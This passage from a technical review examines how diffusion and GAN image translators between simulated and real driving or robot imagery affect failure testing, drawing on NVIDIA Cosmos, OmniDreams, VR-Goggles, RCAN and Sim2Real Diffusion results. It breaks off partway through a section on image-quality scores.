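Take a clean picture $x$ and an array of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which describes the translator Cosmos-Transfer2.5, mixes them as

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the picture is clean and at $t=1$ only noise is left. A network $u$ receives the mixture, the noise level $t$ and a description $c$, such as a caption. Training reduces the squared error

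$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2,$$

so the network learns the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Many clean pictures could lie behind one noisy mixture, and the network learns the average direction over all of them.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and steps backwards, $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, u(x_t, t, c)$, until $t$ reaches zero. The early steps determine the layout and the late ones the texture. Video models typically take 35 to 50 steps, and versions trained for speed take two to four.

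Most large models add noise to a compressed code instead of to pixels. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) uses 48 numbers to represent the 3,072 colour values in a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. This compression may lose a distant lane marking a few pixels wide before the model adds any noise.

### Starting from the simulator frame

The simplest diffusion translator is SDEdit, an image-editing method from 2021. It adds noise to the simulator frame $y$ up to a level $t_0$, then denoises it with a caption such as "photograph of a country road". The noise destroys the rendered texture and the model replaces it with photographic texture, while shapes still visible through the noise stay in place. The method needs no training on simulator images.

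Everything depends on $t_0$. Suppose a feature differs from its surroundings by a contrast $a$ and covers $n$ pixels. Noising shrinks the contrast to $(1-t_0)a$, while the noise averaged over those pixels has a typical size of $t_0/\sqrt{n}$. The feature therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1-t_0}{t_0}\; a\sqrt{n}.$$

When $S$ falls below about 2 or 3, the feature looks much like a random fluctuation, and the model draws whatever its training images usually showed in similar places. The table uses invented contrasts and sizes.

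| Feature | $a$ | $n$ | $S$ at $t_0=0.3$ | $S$ at $t_0=0.5$ | $S$ at $t_0=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface against grass | 0.2 | 10,000 | 47 | 20 | 5 |
| One dash of a lane line | 0.4 | 100 | 9.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lit lamp of a distant traffic light | 0.5 | 16 | 4.7 | 2 | 0.5 |

No single noise level removes a large-scale rendered look and keeps small objects. At 0.8, the road is still in place, but the dash and the lamp are gone. At 0.3, all three remain, but so does much of the rendered look, because flat lighting and uniform asphalt are large features.

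A setting that works at one resolution also fails at another, since doubling the width and height of the image doubles $S$. To compensate, the training of Cosmos-Transfer2.5's base model replaces $t$ with $\beta t/(1+(\beta-1)t)$, which divides $S$ by $\beta$. During training, $\beta$ increased from 1 for small images to 5 for 720p video. At $\beta = 5$, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.83.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a report on a video model for driving simulation, describes a variant of the model that does not require choosing $t_0$. NVIDIA retrained the model to start from a flawed rendering instead of noise, using pairs of flawed renderings and clean target images. The retrained model removes blur and ghosting from street scenes that another program reconstructed from recordings. The only evidence that it preserves the road layout is a set of example pictures.

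### Guidance from an image and a sentence

InstructPix2Pix, an editing model from 2022, starts from pure noise but receives the original image $y$ at every step, along with an instruction $c$ such as "make it snow". Each step runs the network three times and combines the results:

$$\tilde u = u(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[u(y,\varnothing) - u(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[u(y,c) - u(y,\varnothing)],$$

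where $\varnothing$ marks an input left out. The image scale $s_I$ pulls the output towards the original picture and the text scale $s_T$ pushes it towards the instruction. With both at 1 the formula reduces to $u(y,c)$. Larger values extrapolate. If the three predictions for one number are 0, 0.4 and 0.5, then $s_I=1.5$ and $s_T=7.5$ give 1.35, far outside anything the network predicted.

Neither scale applies to a specific region or object, so neither guarantees that any part of the image is preserved. A higher $s_I$ makes the road more likely to keep its shape, but also more likely to keep its rendered look.

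The video model in NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) has a similar pair of weights, one for the text and one for a control video that fixes the structure of the scene. NVIDIA found that separate weights worked better than a single one, because the best balance depends on the kind of control.

A text prompt can override the control input even without extrapolation. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* reports a failure case, with both guidance weights set to 1, in which a simulated robot held a shoe above an empty table. The depth control came from that scene, but the prompt described a shoe on the counter, and the model drew it there. A policy acting on that image would reach for a shoe the robot was already holding. For a driving test, it seems safer for prompts to describe only weather, light and surfaces, and not objects or their positions.

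### Masks that protect the road

Inpainting redraws only part of an image. The tester marks the pixels to keep with a mask, and at every denoising step the program overwrites those pixels with the originals, noised to the current level. Pasting the original pixels back at the end makes the kept area identical to the input. A simulator can supply an exact mask of the road because it records which pixels belong to it.

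Masking is the only one of these controls that comes with a guarantee, and it guarantees only that the marked pixels stay unchanged. If the prompt turns a sunny day into an overcast one, the hard shadows of trees stay on the road under a grey sky. An added building casts no shadow on the protected road, and added rain leaves the road dry. A car ahead can change shape or vanish unless the mask includes it. The border of the mask can also leave a seam along the road edge, where a lane-keeping network is likely to be sensitive.

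A road mask can also preserve false alarms. If the network failed because the asphalt looked rendered, translation leaves that asphalt unchanged, and the failure may well recur. Inpainting is therefore better suited to testing whether the surroundings caused a failure than whether the road's appearance did.

A softer alternative is to apply a control to only part of the picture. The Cosmos-Transfer2.5 paper redrew 100 recordings of a robot putting an apple in a bowl, with an edge control over the whole image and a second control, a slightly blurred copy of the original, on the robot's pixels only. A policy was then trained on the originals and five redrawn versions of each. On the real robot, it succeeded in 24 of 30 trials (three in each of ten settings), while a policy trained with ordinary changes of brightness and colour succeeded in 5. The recorded movements evidently still fitted the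 redrawn pictures well enough to learn from, but a failure test can't average out an occasional wrong picture as training can.

### Edge, depth and segmentation controls

ControlNet, published in 2023, guides a diffusion model with a second image that shows the scene's structure. It freezes the original model, adds a trainable copy of some of its layers, and feeds the control image through the copy into the frozen network. Training data is easy to produce because a program can compute an edge or depth map from any photograph. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 applies the same idea to video, with four control blocks spaced through the network and a separately trained branch for each kind of control.

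In the next table, the descriptions of what each control contains are deductions, and the measurements come from *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*. The team generated videos for 600 clips, extracted the same kinds of map from them, and compared these with maps of the original clips. Edge agreement and region overlap run from 0 to 1, and a lower depth error is better.

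| Control | What it describes | What it leaves open | Edge agreement | Depth error | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Outlines, including painted lines | Colour, material, which lamp is lit | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Depth | Distance and shape of surfaces | Anything flat: lane paint, sign faces, shadows | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation | Which pixels form one region | Everything inside a region | 0.14 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
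| Blurred video | Coarse colour and layout | Thin lines, lettering, distant objects | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| All four, equal weights | All of the above | Fine colour and texture | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The generated video doesn't follow any of these controls exactly. Even with an edge map as input, edge agreement reached only 0.49. Some of the shortfall is harmless, since new asphalt grain or foliage adds edges, but the score doesn't distinguish these from a missing lane line. A control also doesn't always best preserve the feature it encodes. Blurred video preserved depth better than the depth map did, and the segmentation control had the lowest region overlap of all the controls.

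Depth alone is a poor conditioning input for lane-keeping tests because lane paint has no thickness and so doesn't show up in a depth map, including one from a renderer's depth buffer. An edge map of a traffic light outlines the three lamps but doesn't show which one is lit, so the translator may turn a red light green. A tester can catch this error by comparing the lamp's colour in the translated frame with the state stored in the simulator.

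### Flicker, and mistakes that last

A translator that processes each frame separately starts each one from fresh noise. Details that the controls don't specify, such as the pattern of cracks in the asphalt, therefore change from frame to frame, and the video flickers. Using the same noise for every frame reduces the flicker, but the noise stays fixed in the image while the road moves through it, so texture tends to slide along the road with the car.

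Because each frame brings a new error, the effects on steering partly cancel. Suppose translation adds an error of typical size $\sigma$ to the curvature that the network commands. Over $N$ frames of length $\Delta t$ at speed $v$, and with no correction, the car's heading changes by about

$$v\,\Delta t\,\sigma\sqrt{N} \quad\text{(independent errors)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad v\,\Delta t\,\sigma N \quad\text{(a lasting error)}.$$

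At 10 metres per second and 20 frames per second, with $\sigma = 0.005$ per metre, two seconds of flicker turn the car by about 0.9 degrees, while a constant error of the same size turns it by 5.7 degrees.

Flicker thus does limited harm to a network that steers from one frame at a time. It does more harm to a controller that compares frames, for example to estimate the speed of the car ahead, because changing texture looks like motion. It can also cause the steering to violate a smoothness requirement, and it makes failures hard to repeat because a different random seed produces different details. Running each scenario with several seeds at least shows how often the outcome changes.

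Video models reduce flicker by generating several frames together and by taking earlier output as input for the next frames. This also makes errors persist, because once the model has drawn a false kerb, the frames containing it make the model more likely to draw it again. A video can therefore score high on temporal consistency while showing the same incorrect lane line in every frame.

Errors also build up as a video gets longer. OmniDreams generates video in short chunks, each based on the one before. The paper reports the Fréchet video distance for each five-second quarter of its 20-second videos. This measure compares summary features of generated and real video, and is lower when they are more alike. It rose from 95.5 in the first quarter to 268.4 in the last, compared with 409.2 in the last quarter under an earlier version of the training. A hazard 18 seconds into a test therefore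 appears in less realistic images than one at 3 seconds, which could cause failures that have more to do with the length of the run than with the hazard.

### Models that redraw a rendered video

Two kinds of video model are called simulator-to-real translation. One takes a control video computed from the rendered scene, such as its edges or depth. The other takes a drawing of the lanes with boxes for the vehicles and pedestrians, and generates the rest. Some NVIDIA models come in both versions.

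Cosmos-Transfer2.5 and Cosmos 3 work in the first way. Cosmos 3 takes the control video as part of its input, next to the text, instead of using a separate branch for each control. On 600 clips, a third of them driving, its two model sizes scored 0.49 and 0.50 for edge agreement, against 0.45 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, and 0.72 and 0.71 for region overlap, against 0.68. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 had scored 0.49 for edges in its own report, so these figures can be safely compared only within one study.

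In a closed loop, the model also cannot use future frames, because they depend on what the controller does next, and 50 denoising steps per image would take too long. Baresi and colleagues avoided this delay by training a CycleGAN on images from diffusion models and running the CycleGAN in the loop. NVIDIA's team instead trained a fast video model, Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer, from a slow one that uses the whole clip at once. The fast model uses only past frames and takes four denoising steps. It is also trained on its own output so that it learns to continue from imperfect frames.

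The faster model gave less control over the output. Edge agreement fell from 0.47 for the slow model to 0.34 for the fast one, and depth error rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while region overlap barely changed. In one failure case, boxes and part of a shelf appear on warehouse floor that was empty in the source. In another, a vehicle's proportions change during a passing manoeuvre, and its front and rear become confused.

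The same team also compared plain simulator rendering with translated frames in closed-loop tests. A simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple on a plate, using a policy trained on 402 demonstrations by a real robot. The policy received either the simulator's own rendering or frames that the fast model generated from the simulator's depth map and a text prompt. Only the images differed between the two conditions, since the starting positions and physics were the same. With the policy saved after 15,000 training steps, the robot succeeded in 22 of 32 runs with plain rendering and 27 of 32 with translated frames.

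That result makes the translator look better than it is, because the team had tuned the text prompt with this version of the policy and these starting positions. Across the other five saved versions, the policy succeeded in 92 of 160 trials with the simulator's rendering and 90 of 160 with translation. The combined paired outcomes for all six versions show the failures more clearly.

| 192 paired runs | Succeeds with translation | Fails with translation |
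|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with plain rendering | 86 | 28 |
| Fails with plain rendering | 31 | 47 |

There were 78 failures before translation and 75 after, but only 47 were the same. Translation removed 31 of the original failures and added 28 new ones. If the two sets of outcomes were unrelated, about 32 failures would have coincided by chance, so the overlap is real but modest. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since both the policy and the translator involve random choices and the team did not report repeats of the untranslated runs. The experiment has no matching runs on the real robot, so it is unclear whether the lost failures were false alarms. It does show that the number of failures can stay nearly the same while many of the failing scenarios change.

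### Models that draw the scene from a map

For driving, NVIDIA's models mostly take the second route. The control video shows lane lines, road boundaries, crossings, signs and traffic lights from a detailed map, with shaded boxes for vehicles and people. A text prompt sets the weather, the time of day and the look of the region. The map has no shadows, cracks, puddles or tar seams, and the process does not require any of the simulator's own rendered images.

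This is a serious limit for failure preservation. If a network left its lane in the simulator because of a shadow across the lane edge, a model that generates images from the map has no information about that shadow. The scenario may fail again or pass, but the comparison can't establish that the same image content was responsible. Such a model can test whether a road layout and traffic situation are difficult under many different appearances.

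The Cosmos 3 report uses AVBench-C, a set of 486 single-camera driving clips, to measure how well the output follows the map. Trained annotators compared each video with an overlay of the expected road. They gave 3 points if lanes, crossings and other objects were mostly in the right places, 2 if a few lanes were missing, and 1 if most were missing or misplaced. They rated realism separately on the same scale.

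| Model | Lane lines (1–3) | Realism (1–3) | Match of moving objects | Match of fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super | 2.45 | 2.86 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 2.50 | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5, driving version | 2.47 | 2.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Realism improved clearly from one generation to the next, while the lane lines stayed the same. With an average of 2.5, between a quarter and a half of the clips scored below 3, if each clip received one whole-number score. That is a high rate of possible road artifacts for a lane-keeping test, and the more realistic images make them harder to notice.

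The November 2026 models extend this approach to as many as 11 cameras and a laser scanner. On 319 traffic scenarios, annotators scored lane fidelity at 2.54 for the fast model, Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto, 2.43 for its slow counterpart and 2.28 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5. Traffic lights scored 2.24, 1.83 and 1.59, in the same order. These controls came from an imperfect perception system, so part of the error may lie in the input. An automatic check, with a perfect score of 1, matched objects in the video to boxes in the control. The fast model scored 0.85 for vehicles but only 0.39 for pedestrians and 0.43 for cyclists. The checker also makes mistakes, but with a pedestrian score this low, a tester should inspect every pedestrian failure for a person the model left out or invented.

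A translator for several cameras must also keep their views consistent, so that a car seen in two views is the same car in the same place. NVIDIA's team matched points between overlapping views in 91 held-out recordings and measured how far the matches departed from the geometry of the cameras. Without a starting photograph, the error was 2.01 for the slow model, 2.60 for the fast one and 2.51 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5. The corresponding errors between consecutive frames were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53. Human raters gave the fast model 2.98 out of 3 for agreement of lane markings between cameras, but 2.54 for the lanes' fidelity to the map.

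### A driving policy inside generated video

OmniDreams is the most complete attempt to put such a model in a loop with a driving policy. The sequence starts with a photograph. The policy plans a path, and a simulator called AlpaSim, which tracks the road, the traffic and the car, computes where the car and other road users will be. OmniDreams then generates the next frames from the resulting map view, a text prompt and its own recent output. The policy receives these frames and plans again.

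The team ran an existing lane detector on the output to measure whether lanes stay where the map puts them. It scored 0.828 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false lanes. The results table has no score for the same detector on real video, so readers can't separate the detector's errors from the model's. Switching to a faster decoder, the component that turns the compressed code back into pixels, lowered the score to 0.813 and raised the sideways error of distant lane points from 0.313 to 0.352. Speed settings can therefore move the lane lines slightly, so testers should keep them fixed throughout a comparison.

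All these models produce video in chunks. The table gives typical times on NVIDIA's data-centre processors, and the last column shows how much driving one chunk covers at 30 frames per second.

| Model | Cameras | Processors | Frames per chunk | Time to generate | Driving time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | 1 | 1 | 8 | 118 ms | 267 ms |
| OmniDreams | 4 | 16 | 16 | 151 ms | 533 ms |
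| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto | 1 | 1 | 12 | 364 ms | 400 ms |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto | 7 | 16 | 12 | 583 ms | 400 ms |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 403 ms | 133 ms |

Slow generation only makes a test take longer, because a simulator can stop its clock, but the length of the chunk can affect the result. AlpaSim has to fix the paths of the car and the traffic for the whole chunk before OmniDreams draws it, so in the four-camera version the policy can react only every 533 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 5.3 metres between reactions. A curvature error of 0.01 per metre then moves it 14 centimetres sideways before the policy can correct it, compared with about a millimetre between frames at 20 frames per second. A policy that plans several seconds ahead can cope with this, but a network like DAVE-2, which issues a new command for every frame, might leave its lane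 simply because it has to hold each command for too long.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares how policies rank in video generated by OmniDreams and in NuRec, a program that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders them from new positions. Four policies ran through 501 scenes of 20 seconds in each. Their order by total collisions and road departures was the same in both. The paper treats this as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world.

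The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24, and three of these policies were the same one using four, two or one of its cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The fourth was built from OmniDreams itself. Matching totals also don't show that the policies failed in the same scenes, as the robot experiment showed. NuRec is also a simulator. The team counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec's images stay close to the original recording, but the policies' decisions and their consequences were still simulated.

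None of these measurements compares a driving policy's failures in generated video with its failures on a real road. The benchmarks for Cosmos-Transfer2.5 and Cosmos 3 score the video without a driving policy in the loop, and the OmniDreams comparison is between two simulators. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* leaves the question of how useful the models are with a policy to separate closed-loop validation.

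## Translating real frames into the simulator's style

Real-to-sim translation has two uses. In the first, a translator on the vehicle converts camera frames to the simulator's style so that a controller trained only in simulation can drive on a real road. In the second, engineers translate a recording of a real failure into the simulator's style and check whether the controller also fails on the translated frames. If it does, they can probably reproduce and study the failure in the simulator. The main methods all come from the first use. The term "Real2Sim" is ambiguous because *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for feeding real data back into a simulator to make its scenes more faithful.

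*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Truong, Chernova and Batra, 2020) explains that engineers who translate real frames into the simulator's style need to retrain only the translator if the camera changes. A new sim-to-real translator would change the images that the controller trains on, so the controller would need retraining too. Truong, Chernova and Batra used a CycleGAN as their translator and tested it between simulators, not on a physical robot.

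### VR-Goggles and the shift loss

*VR-Goggles for Robots* starts from CycleGAN, adds CyCADA's semantic loss where the simulator supplies labels, and trains one translator per real environment on about 2,000 images. Its own contribution is a remedy for flicker. A generator that shrinks the image by a factor of $K$ on the way through processes it on a grid $K$ pixels wide. If the input moves by exactly $K$ pixels, the output moves with it, but a move of one pixel can produce quite different textures. The shift loss penalises this:

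$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,i,\,j}\,\big\lVert S_{ij}(G_S(x)) - G_S(S_{ij}(x)) \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S_{ij}$ moves a picture by $i$ pixels across and $j$ down, each drawn at random from 1 to $K-1$. Moving the frame and then translating it should give the same picture as translating it and then moving it. The loss needs no video for training. In a separate test on artistic styles, it gave steadier video than training on measured motion between frames in 18 of 20 comparisons.

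The shift loss also rules out the mirrored road that CycleGAN's main losses permit, because shifting a picture to the right and then mirroring it has the same effect as mirroring it and then shifting it to the left. The loss still permits a false lane line that moves with the scene.

The team tested driving in CARLA, using heavy rain as a substitute for real-world conditions. The controller had learned from human-style demonstrations in three kinds of weather, and the translators converted heavy-rain frames to the style of each. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

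| Task | Heavy rain, no translator | CycleGAN | CycleGAN with shift loss | Training weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 64 | 96 | 100 | 97 |
| One turn | 36 | 61 | 76 | 85 |
| Full route | 0 | 43 | 61 | 84 |
| Full route with traffic | 0 | 35 | 56 | 75 |

For controllers trained in one kind of weather, the shift loss made no difference on the one-turn task and slightly lowered success on the straight road, but it still helped on the longer routes.

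The physical test used a small wheeled robot that had learned in a simulated office to drive to a chair. In the real office, it succeeded in 0% of runs without a translator, 60% with CycleGAN and 100% with the shift loss added. The paper doesn't give the number of runs. It attributes CycleGAN's failures to inconsistent frames, which left the robot standing still or turning on the spot with the chair in view. The team also translated real night-time street images into simulated daylight for a driving controller, but the paper shows only two example sequences and gives no success rate.

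### RCAN and the canonical style

James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, trained a translator without any real images. Their method, RCAN, builds on domain randomisation, which varies textures and lighting at random during training so that reality looks like one more variation. Usually the controller itself has to cope with this variety. RCAN leaves that work to the translator:

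1. The simulator freezes a scene and renders it with random textures and lights.
2. It renders the same scene again in one fixed, plain style, the canonical style. The background, tray and robot arm have uniform colours, the light stays in one place, and the objects keep their textures.
3. The translator learns to turn the first picture into the second. Because the pictures are paired, the loss can compare them directly. The translator must also predict the scene's depth and object outlines, and an adversarial loss keeps the output sharp.
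4. On the robot, the translator receives real frames and treats them as another random variation.

The task was to pick up unfamiliar objects, with 102 attempts on each of several robot arms.

| Training images | Success in simulation | On real robots | After 5,000 more real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical style only | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Heavy randomisation, no translator | 98% | 33% | 85% |
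| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 580,000 real grasps | – | 87% | 85% |

RCAN doubled the success rate of randomisation alone, but lost most of that advantage after both were trained further on real objects. The simulation results matter more for failure testing. All three controllers trained in simulation failed in 1–2% of attempts there and in 30–79% on the real robots. Differences between simulated and real physics explain some of this gap, but the simulator tests could not even be used to rank the controllers.

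The translator directly caused one of RCAN's failures. A controller trained on real images would detect an empty gripper, reopen it and try again. With RCAN this behaviour became rare, because the controller had trouble distinguishing translation artifacts from a small object between the fingers. James and colleagues had given the controller the original frame along with the translated one, and the behaviour returned after the 5,000 real grasps. They believe the controller had learned to use the original frame.

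### A real car on a real road

Results on a road were less encouraging. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* tested a full-size car on a country lane, using a controller trained in simulation. The car drove 9 metres per human intervention without translation and 10 metres with real-to-sim translation. Holding the wheel straight gave 23 metres. Each of these tests covered only one 250-metre lap, so small differences mean little, but translation clearly didn't make the car drivable.

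A model that learned translation and steering together drove 3 kilometres without intervention. The team found that the model could typically drive on town streets "if, and only if" the visual translation succeeded. When the translator turned a parked or passing car into footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

### Sim2Real Diffusion

Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Real Diffusion*, used a diffusion model on the vehicle to redraw real frames in the simulator's style during driving. A network trained only on simulated driving steers using the redrawn frames. "Sim2Real" refers to the controller's move from simulation to reality, although the image translation goes from real to simulated.

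Samak and colleagues compared translation in both directions before choosing one. Redrawn real frames stayed closer to their originals, with a perceptual difference of 0.25, compared with 0.60 for redrawn simulator frames. They explain that simplifying a complex picture is easier than inventing realistic detail. But the redrawn real frames were also further from their target style (5.4 against 4.1 on the paper's scale), so they may have stayed closer to their originals partly because the model changed them less.

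Training needs only 5 to 10 simulator images. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, to associate the style of these images with an invented trigger word that names the simulator, the vehicle's scale and the type of environment. Fine-tuning took between 2 and 22 minutes, depending on the processor. During driving, the model receives the camera frame, a text prompt with the trigger word and, optionally, one simulator image as an example of the style.

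The experiments used two vehicles:

- Nigel is a small indoor car. In simulation it learned on a figure-of-eight track with white lane markings on a smooth green mat. The real track was black tissue on a creased, shiny green tablecloth, with cardboard boxes around it and a different camera.
- Hunter is a larger off-road vehicle with a DAVE-2 network. It learned on a simulated dirt road and drove on real pavements, both straight and curved, some with obstacles.

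The baselines were a controller trained with domain randomisation and a CycleGAN translator. Each combination had ten trials.

| Vehicle and method | Images used | Average progress along track | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigel, randomisation | 108,000 | 78% | 8 of 10 |
| Nigel, CycleGAN | 3,400 | 89% | 9 of 10 |
| Nigel, diffusion | 10 | 96% | 9 of 10 |
| Hunter, randomisation | 192,000 | 72% | 6 of 10 |
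| Hunter, CycleGAN | 6,000 | 82% | 7 of 10 |
| Hunter, diffusion | 10 | 90% | 9 of 10 |

The saving in training images is large and convincing, but the advantage in success rate is unconvincing. Nigel's results with the two translators were tied. If both translators gave Hunter the same 80% chance of success in each trial, a gap of at least two trials would still arise about 40% of the time. Hunter's figures also cover only the straight path. The paper reports that the vehicles frequently failed without translation but gives no count, so the number of failures that the translator prevented is unknown. The abstract's claim to close over 40% of the visual gap refers to a measure of image style, not driving.

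The translated images differ from the originals in ways that matter for testing. The model drew lane markings on Nigel's track, smoothed the creases and reflections in the cloth, and removed the printing from the boxes. For Hunter, it turned pavement into dirt road and mown lawn into tall dry grass. In an earlier trial, a different model added basketball players and a hoop when run for 30 denoising steps.

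### On the vehicle, the translator is part of the system under test

When a vehicle carries a translator, its wheels receive the command $u_t = f(G_S(x_t))$, where $x_t$ is the real camera frame. The system under test is then the translator $G_S$ and the network $f$ together. If the translator adds a false kerb to the image and the car swerves, that is a genuine failure of the system. The robot that ignored the chair and the gripper that didn't reopen were also genuine failures.

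If engineers use the translator only on recordings in the laboratory, it is test equipment. The car on the road never receives the translated images, so translation errors affect the test result but not the car.

| What the translator does | On the vehicle | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a false lane line | Genuine failure: the car follows it | False alarm |
| Removes an obstacle that the network fails to avoid | Genuine failure: the car hits it | False confidence |
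| Removes glare that misleads the network | Genuine pass: the car stays in its lane | False confidence |
| Takes most of a second per frame | Genuine failure if the car steers too late | A slower test |

Because of this distinction, the flexibility that Truong and colleagues value has a drawback. Replacing the translator doesn't change the controller's weights, but it creates a new system that earlier test results don't cover. Changing the trigger word or the number of denoising steps has the same effect.

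The combined system is awkward to test in a simulator because its translator, $G_S$, is made for real frames. If CycleGAN's other generator, $G_R$, first converted the simulator frame $y$ into a realistic one, the translator would appear nearly faultless. CycleGAN trains the generators so that $G_S(G_R(y)) \approx y$, helped by detail that $G_R$ hides in its output, so the network would receive almost the original simulator frame. A separately trained sim-to-real translator avoids this particular flaw.

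*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) translates real frames into a simpler format than the simulator's camera images. On a full-size van, its software labels each pixel of the camera frame as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on, then projects the labels onto an overhead map of the surrounding 20 by 20 metres. The same conversion works on simulated camera frames, so the controller can be trained and tested with the converter in place. The conversion assumes flat ground and becomes less reliable with distance.

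Translation delay is also part of the system. Samak and colleagues report denoising steps per second rather than frames per second, and don't say how many steps each frame took on the vehicles. The table therefore shows one and five steps per frame, leaves out encoding and decoding time, and uses an assumed speed of 10 metres per second for comparison.

| System | Time per frame | Distance travelled |
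|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Real-AD*, whole onboard cycle | 27 ms | 0.3 m |
| VR-Goggles, whole control cycle | 77 ms | 0.8 m |
| Diffusion on Nigel's computer, 1 step | 141 ms | 1.4 m |
| Diffusion on Nigel's computer, 5 steps | 707 ms | 7.1 m |

A car that enters a bend with a radius of 50 metres and continues straight for 7.1 metres ends up half a metre off its line. Slow vehicles like those in the study can tolerate the 707-millisecond delay, but a road car could not. An ordinary simulator hides the problem by stopping its clock while the software computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a simulator that instead measures the computing time, skips the corresponding control updates and holds the last command. At 20 updates per second, it would skip about 14 updates during that delay.

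### How a cleaner picture can hide the failure

Simulator images usually contain less clutter than real ones, so many real frames correspond to one simulated frame. This makes translation easier but is a problem for replaying failures. If a road with glare and the same road without it are translated into the same image, the network will give the same command for both, even if it fails on one of the originals and passes on the other.

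In an example with invented numbers, a car without a translator drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second, with a low sun on wet asphalt. A bright strip of glare crosses the lane line at a shallow angle, and the network steers along the glare. The correct command is 0, but the network outputs +0.02, which puts the car a metre too far right within a second. Engineers then translate the recording into the style of a simulator that never renders glare. During training, the discriminator learned to identify real frames by such strips, so the translator learned to remove them. In the translated frames the lane line is unbroken, the network outputs +0.001, and the replay passes.

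The controller still has the defect, so engineers who take the pass as evidence that the scene is safe have false confidence. The translator can also remove dirt on the lens or redraw a worn lane marking as a fresh one. If it redraws a night-time failure as daylight, it removes the darkness that may have caused the failure.

*Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) argues that the purpose of translation is to remove details such as tree shadows. These don't change how a human driver steers, so a network should do better without them. In experiments on recorded drives, translating real frames into CARLA's style reduced a steering network's average error from 6.05 to 3.57 on one dataset and from 1.20 to 1.07 on another. The comparison network had the same simulated training but received untranslated real frames.

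Their theoretical argument treats a good picture as one that is simple but still contains what the driver needs. Let $X$ be the camera frame, $Y$ the correct steering command, $H$ the amount of information in a picture, $I$ the information that two things share, and $\beta$ the weight on steering. The benefit of a translator $G$ is then

$$H(X) - H(G(X)) - \beta\,\big[I(X;Y) - I(G(X);Y)\big].$$

The first two terms measure how much simpler the picture becomes, and the bracket measures how much steering information the picture loses. Yang and colleagues assume the bracket is zero, which would make a simpler picture always better.

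That aim is sound for a translator on the vehicle if the assumption holds. But a failure test concerns the command the network actually gives, $f(X)$, rather than the correct command, $Y$. Glare can strongly affect where the network steers, even though it is unrelated to where the road goes. A translator that fully achieved Yang and colleagues' aim would remove every irrelevant detail that misleads the network, and therefore every failure those details cause.

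Their training method makes this worse for a replay. Adversarial training alone did not reliably preserve the road information, so they also rewarded the translator when the network's steering matched the human driver's. In the laboratory, that reward would favor translations that turn failing frames into passing ones.

*FlowSim* (2026) also supports discarding detail. It predicts a driving network's internal features directly, without generating an image. These features looked smoother than those from real frames, but the network's outputs stayed close, which suggests that much of the lost detail doesn't matter in ordinary driving. Failures are rare, though, so a method can match the network's usual behaviour and still miss the few frames where a detail did matter. Stocco and colleagues found that corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on a small physical car than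 in its simulator, which is another reason to distrust a test passed on frames in the simulator's style.

Engineers can check a suspicious pass by restoring the missing detail. In the glare example, they copy the strip's original pixels into the redrawn frame, and the network's output returns to +0.018. As a control, they copy a same-sized patch of ordinary asphalt from the original, seams included, and the output is only +0.002. The glare therefore caused the failure, and the simulator can't reproduce it until someone adds glare to its renderer.

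## Image-quality scores and the behaviour of the driving network

Training a translator produces many versions, and testers have to choose one. Baresi and colleagues saved each of their CycleGANs after every pass through the training images and kept the version with the best Fréchet inception distance, a score that depends only on the pictures. This method takes little effort because it needs no driving, but it makes sense only if a translator with a better score also makes the driving network behave more as it does on real images.

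### Scores for collections of images

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. *HanoiWorld* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

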